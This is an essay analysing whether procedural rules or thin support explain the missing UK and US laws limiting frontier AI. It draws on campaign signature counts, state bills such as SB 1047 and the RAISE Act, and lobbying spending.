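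Conditions on aid would achieve very little, because the countries with leading AI developers do not depend on American aid. Nunn-Lugar's method also fits poorly. The program paid to destroy weapons that governments no longer wanted and could not afford to destroy themselves, whereas AI companies have money and want to keep their models. The closest equivalent for AI would be paying for the equipment and inspectors other countries would need to verify a cap, once their governments had agreed to one.

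## Whether rules or thin support explain the missing laws

Licences, export conditions and inspections would all need a majority in a legislature before anyone could apply them to AI, and so would a compute cap or a ban. The procedural obstacles in London and Washington explain the missing laws only if such a majority exists and the obstacles are holding it back. Written out as an argument, the institutional explanation makes four claims:

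1. Many legislators support limits on frontier AI.
2. They have enough votes to pass one.
3. A rule or an officeholder prevents the vote.
4. If the vote took place, a limit would pass.

Many legislators say they support limits on AI, and Friday timetables, committee chairs and the 60-vote rule have all kept AI bills from a vote. It is much harder to defend the claim that supporters have enough votes to pass these bills, and if they don't, the obstacles are not blocking a majority.

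### Counting the supporters

ControlAI's published list from May 2026 has 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The total of 120 is five fewer than lgonza's for that month. Twenty-five of the 32 sat in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which both held elections two days after lgonza's count, so some may no longer have a seat.

The 44 MPs make up just under 7 per cent of the 650-seat Commons. Twenty-five are Labour, out of about 400 Labour MPs. They also include all four Plaid Cymru MPs, all four Greens elected in 2024 and five of the nine Scottish National Party MPs, but only three Conservatives and one Liberal Democrat. Support is strongest in parties too small to form a government or decide what the Commons debates. If all 44 turned up on a Friday for Alex Sobel's bill, they would be 56 votes short of the 100 needed to end a debate.

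The list surely understates support. Ministers and their aides, perhaps a fifth of the Commons, can hardly sign a statement that presses their own government, and ControlAI has not met most of the other MPs. Roughly half the MPs it has met have signed, and the same rate across all 650 would give about 315 signatures, almost a majority. The true figure is likely to be well below that, because MPs who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who don't.

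Cosponsorship is the nearest equivalent in Congress to a signature. A House bill has one sponsor, the member whose name comes first, and any number of cosponsors (Congressional Research Service, *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills*, 2023). Cosponsors put their names to an actual text, so they commit to more than ControlAI's signers do. Bernhard and Sulkin argue in *Commitment and Consequences* (2013) that cosponsoring a bill makes a promise to support it credible, because a member who then votes against it risks losing colleagues' help later.

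The main AI bills started with few promised votes. Josh Hawley introduced his testing bill with one cosponsor, Richard Blumenthal, and it would need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Greg Casar, who introduced the ban on superintelligence with Bernie Sanders, chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of nearly 100 House members. Even if all of them had cosponsored the ban, it would have been about 120 votes short of the 218 it needed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the ban "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

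A bill with few named supporters may still pass. Only 218 members signed the petition on the Epstein files, but 427 then voted for the bill. In 1999, 62 senators signed the letter asking for a delay on the test ban treaty, but only 48 voted for the treaty. Signature counts can be lower or higher than the eventual vote, and the size of the gap depends on how much a member risks by signing.

### What a signature costs

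The political scientist David Mayhew described position-taking in his 1974 book *Congress: The Electoral Connection*, which assumes that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected. A member can rarely persuade voters that he or she was responsible for a law, because hundreds of others voted too. But the member gets full credit for a speech, a signature or a bill, whether or not anything comes of it. Mayhew's theory therefore predicts many statements on popular subjects and much less work on passing laws, even if every member sincerely believes the statements.

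The theory fits Westminster less well, because British voters mostly choose a party. It also fits ControlAI's signers imperfectly. The campaign's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza estimates that the emails directly produced only five to ten signatures. Most signers heard a briefing first, so persuasion probably mattered more than pressure from voters. Signing still carried little political risk for Labour MPs, whose manifesto had made the same promise.

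The bigger problem is that the signers asked only for "binding regulation", which need not mean a ban or a cap. Yet Sobel mentioned the hundred-odd signatures while arguing in LabourList for outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence.

The September letter to Andy Burnham is better evidence of support for a ban, because its 70 or more signers did ask for one. There were at least four-fifths as many signers as there are MPs and peers on ControlAI's list, so support for a ban is deeper than the statement's wording suggests. If the signers were split evenly between the two Houses, as the list is, about 35 were MPs.

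Fewer MPs sign on as the request gets closer to a vote. Sobel and 11 other MPs signed his kill switch amendment, and at least three of them, George Freeman, Samantha Niblett and Iqbal Mohamed, are not on ControlAI's May list. He proposed the amendment in March, before some of the statement's signers had heard from ControlAI, so the drop from 44 to 12 overstates how much less willing MPs are to back a clause than to sign a statement. Private members' bills are even weaker evidence of support. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), MPs often propose bills without government backing to raise awareness.

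MPs who pledge to support a bill may not vote for it when ministers object, as happened with the Climate and Nature Bill. Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat MP, brought the bill to its second reading on 24 January 2025. Its campaign counted 191 MPs as supporters, according to Zero Hour's *So, what’s next for the CAN Bill campaign?*. The government proposed adjourning the debate, which would delay the bill until July, and won by 120 votes to 7, as BBC News' *Climate and Nature Bill falls as MPs vote to end debate* reported. Beyond the Vote's *Motion to adjourn debate* records that 519 MPs did not vote.

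The seven votes understate the bill's support. Savage had agreed to work with ministers and did not press for a vote on the bill itself, so her allies had little reason to rebel. Warren, a campaigner, claims in the blog post *Government tries to bury the Bill… But we're bringing it back* that the government threatened a three-line whip because it feared a mass rebellion. Zero Hour complained that ministers had not allowed a free vote. The whips and the timetable did stop the bill, as the institutional explanation predicts. But most of the 191 MPs were not ready to defy the whips for it, and ControlAI has signed up fewer than a quarter as many.

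In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied a three-line whip to vote for a referendum on leaving the European Union. They lost heavily, but 15 months later David Cameron promised one. The rebels were more than a quarter of his MPs, enough to threaten his control of the party. Twenty-five Labour MPs asking their party to keep a promise do not threaten Burnham's control of Labour.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

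The People's Pledge, which campaigned for that referendum, is one of eight British campaigns that lgonza and a co-writer compared with ControlAI's. The others included the two climate campaigns (the Big Ask and Zero Hour), a Conservative environmental network, and a charity that has lobbied on global poverty for 40 years. The writers collected figures on how many politicians each campaign recruited, how fast, and with how many staff. They also listed the advantages each had at launch, such as founders with connections in Parliament, famous supporters, or a public that already agreed.

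ControlAI did very well by these measures, recruiting about 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge and 45 for Zero Hour. It had only about three staff working on Parliament and started with none of the advantages on the list. The paper concludes that ControlAI's briefings are among the fastest and cheapest ways to recruit supporters, and that donors should give it more money.

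Some ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, the group the writers belong to, and the writers invited ControlAI to comment on the draft. They published their assessment so that others could criticise it, but some of their choices still make the campaign look better than it was. For example, they rate signing ControlAI's statement as a costly commitment, although it was not costly for Labour MPs.

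ControlAI's figure of 94 a year also includes devolved members, while the figures for Zero Hour and the People's Pledge include only Westminster politicians. Without the devolved members, ControlAI's rate falls to about 70 a year. Counting only MPs, who matter most for passing a law, it falls to about 35. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs over five and a half years, which is also about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge recruited its 87 MPs in one year. ControlAI's speed therefore no longer stands out, though its result is still impressive for three people working on a subject that few MPs had thought about.

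The study measured signatures, not laws, and warns that sign-ups are not the same as policy. Two of the eight campaigns preceded a major national decision. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of the Big Ask before the Climate Change Act. The People's Pledge began when 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum, according to a poll the study cites. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 people, but only about a quarter of them live in Britain.

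### What states have passed

American states offer a partial test of whether a limit on AI would pass under easier rules. California and New York have no filibuster, so a bill needs only a simple majority in each chamber. Democrats held both chambers and the governor's office in both states when the legislatures took up frontier AI.

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It passed in August 2024 with votes from about three-quarters of the state senate and roughly 60 per cent of the Assembly. So a majority supported strict safety rules in the state where most leading American developers have their headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost regardless of how people would use them. An override would have required two-thirds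 of each chamber, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

Wiener followed with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In New York, both chambers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it to more closely match California's law. The changes also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

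| Duty on the largest developers | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Hire outside auditors | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |

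The publishing and reporting duties survived, but not those that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. The institutional explanation works well here, because in both states a majority voted for stricter rules than the governor would accept. But none of the three bills, even in its original form, capped computing power, paused training or banned superintelligence. These were also two of the most Democratic legislatures in the country, so their votes are weak evidence of what Congress would do under simple-majority rules.

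In 2026 the Maine legislature went further and passed a halt, though on data centres, not AI models. The bill would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed it on 24 April. She wrote in her veto letter that "a moratorium is appropriate", but she objected that the bill made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill (quoted in Budion, *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*, 2026). Nearly all Democratic legislators had backed the bill, but its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

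Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a weaker bill that would have set rules for data centres without halting them. The state senate had passed it 26 to 3. The House voted 83 to 52 to override the veto, seven votes short of two-thirds, because all 52 Republicans present sided with the governor. Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727* adds that many members were absent. As with the Colorado pipeline bill in Congress, support that had looked broad shrank once backing the bill meant defying the leader of the members' own party.

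Mills's letter gave electricity prices and the environment as the reasons for a moratorium, so the Maine vote is weak evidence about superintelligence. It does suggest that legislators will vote to halt something when their constituents can see the harm it does. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal version, which would stop construction until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and energy. Unlike Maine's, it has no end date, and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026.

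### Lobbying and campaign money

Another explanation is that companies have used political spending to delay these laws. In the United States, much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By June 2026 it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million, according to federal filings reported by WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) put the total raised at over $100 million, possibly because it counted pledges or money outside those filings. The group had $31 million left in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

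Supporters of AI safety rules had money too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want such rules. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups that called themselves pro-safety had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while pro-innovation groups had spent $22 million. It concluded that the companies had got very little in return across 35 elections. Most candidates either side backed won their primaries, but both sides seem to have picked likely winners.

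The industry's clearest success was against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future campaigned against him, and he lost a crowded Democratic primary for Congress in June, though he might have lost anyway. Other politicians may still have concluded that writing an AI safety law attracts well-funded opponents, which would discourage bills without showing up in voting records. According to the tracker Citation Needed, Leading the Future and its allies had spent about $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans, so any such effect would fall mainly on Democrats.

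Campaign money cannot explain the missing British law, because British election law keeps spending far lower. The companies' advantage there is access to ministers. Lgonza found that industry and pro-AI organisations had 314 meetings about AI with ministers in the technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025, about five a week. Industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, more than all the non-industry organisations combined. Ministers who hear mostly from companies will probably know their objections better than anyone else's.

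Procedure also helps companies that lobby against a bill. They need to persuade only one committee chair, a few negotiators or a governor, while the bill's supporters have to win at every stage. Nvidia got a measure on chip sales removed from the 2025 defence bill this way, after the Senate had voted for a version that included it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which passed. Company opposition seems to matter most for bills that impose strict duties. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more federal oversight, and Cappelletti describes Trump as at odds with them over it.

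### China and doubts about the danger

Some legislators would vote against limits under any procedure, because they think limits would give China the lead. The institutional explanation leaves out their opposition, which is part of why support is thin. What has advanced fits this motive fairly well. Measures to keep chips from China got into the defence bill, and disclosure rules, which hardly slow anyone down, became law in two states. Measures that would slow American training did not advance in Congress.

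According to Sanders and Casar's summary, their proposal would address the worry about China by making it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone anywhere from building superintelligence. But the ban at home would apply whether or not China agreed to one. The 1992 limit on nuclear testing won over doubtful senators partly because it let the United States resume testing if another country tested after September 1996. A ban with a similar clause might get more votes, though it would give companies a reason to exaggerate what China was doing.

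Other legislators are not convinced that the danger is real, near, or preventable by law. The experts they consult disagree with one another. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who expects "an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. An OpenAI safety researcher who also endorsed the bill said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the British government was also struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

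In ControlAI's own results, about half of the politicians who attended a briefing and were not already supporters did not sign its request for binding regulation. Some were probably cautious about any public statement, and some may sign later. But they had all agreed to the meeting and heard the case from professional advocates, so a guaranteed Friday debate would not have changed their minds.

The evidence points to different explanations for different laws. Thin support better explains the failure of a ban, a pause or a compute cap, because no national legislature has shown anything near a majority for one. The rules made those defeats less visible. For testing and incident reporting, the rules explain more. Majorities in two states passed such requirements, cross-party pairs of senators proposed them, and in Britain a governing party promised binding rules and then did not introduce a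 bill. But the stalled Senate talks suggest that members who want some law may still disagree on its text, which fits Keith Krehbiel's account of committees better than the cartel theory.

### The case for keeping the obstacles

Many people who want limits on AI would like to remove the obstacles to passing them. Their opponents reply that the obstacles exist to stop hasty and badly written laws, and they have an example in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason, a libertarian magazine, examined the bill in November 2026. The bill would outlaw any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, such as being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would make it a crime to develop, possess or fund systems that the leading companies already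 use. Its penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Sanders and Casar could answer that they meant to stop the leading companies, and that a law covering only future systems would arrive too late. That position is coherent, but it gives the precursor rule much the same effect as the temporary pause, with no end date, and voters who read about a ban on superintelligence would not expect that. A committee would at least have made the sponsors say whether they meant to stop the leading companies now or restrict only future systems.

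The obstacles also protect existing limits. The 60-vote rule makes it as hard for Congress to cancel the states' AI laws as to pass a ban. NOTUS reported that two attempts to cancel those laws failed in 2025 because members of both parties opposed the attempts, the first time in the Senate's 99–1 vote. If a simple majority could pass any bill quickly, a Republican Congress might have overridden SB 53 within months of Newsom signing it. The rule would also protect a future ban, since opponents would need 60 senators to repeal it.

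One weakness of this defence is that companies go on training more capable models during the delay. Supporters of a ban who think superintelligence could arrive within a few years have good reason to see a slow procedure as a decision against them.

Some obstacles improve bills, while others only block them. Committee hearings, clause-by-clause scrutiny and a second chamber let people find a wrong cross-reference or a definition that covers too much. Talking out a bill at 2.30 on a Friday or declining to hold a markup corrects nothing in it. Both kept the AI bills of 2026 from the examination that critics said they needed. Rand Paul's complaint that senators had not had time to study the kill switch bill would have been a reason to send it to a committee, but the Senate held no hearing on it before the election.

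The need to win over opponents has already changed one proposal. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. Reason points out that his existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so he would first have to decide how much help from AI a company's researchers can legally have.
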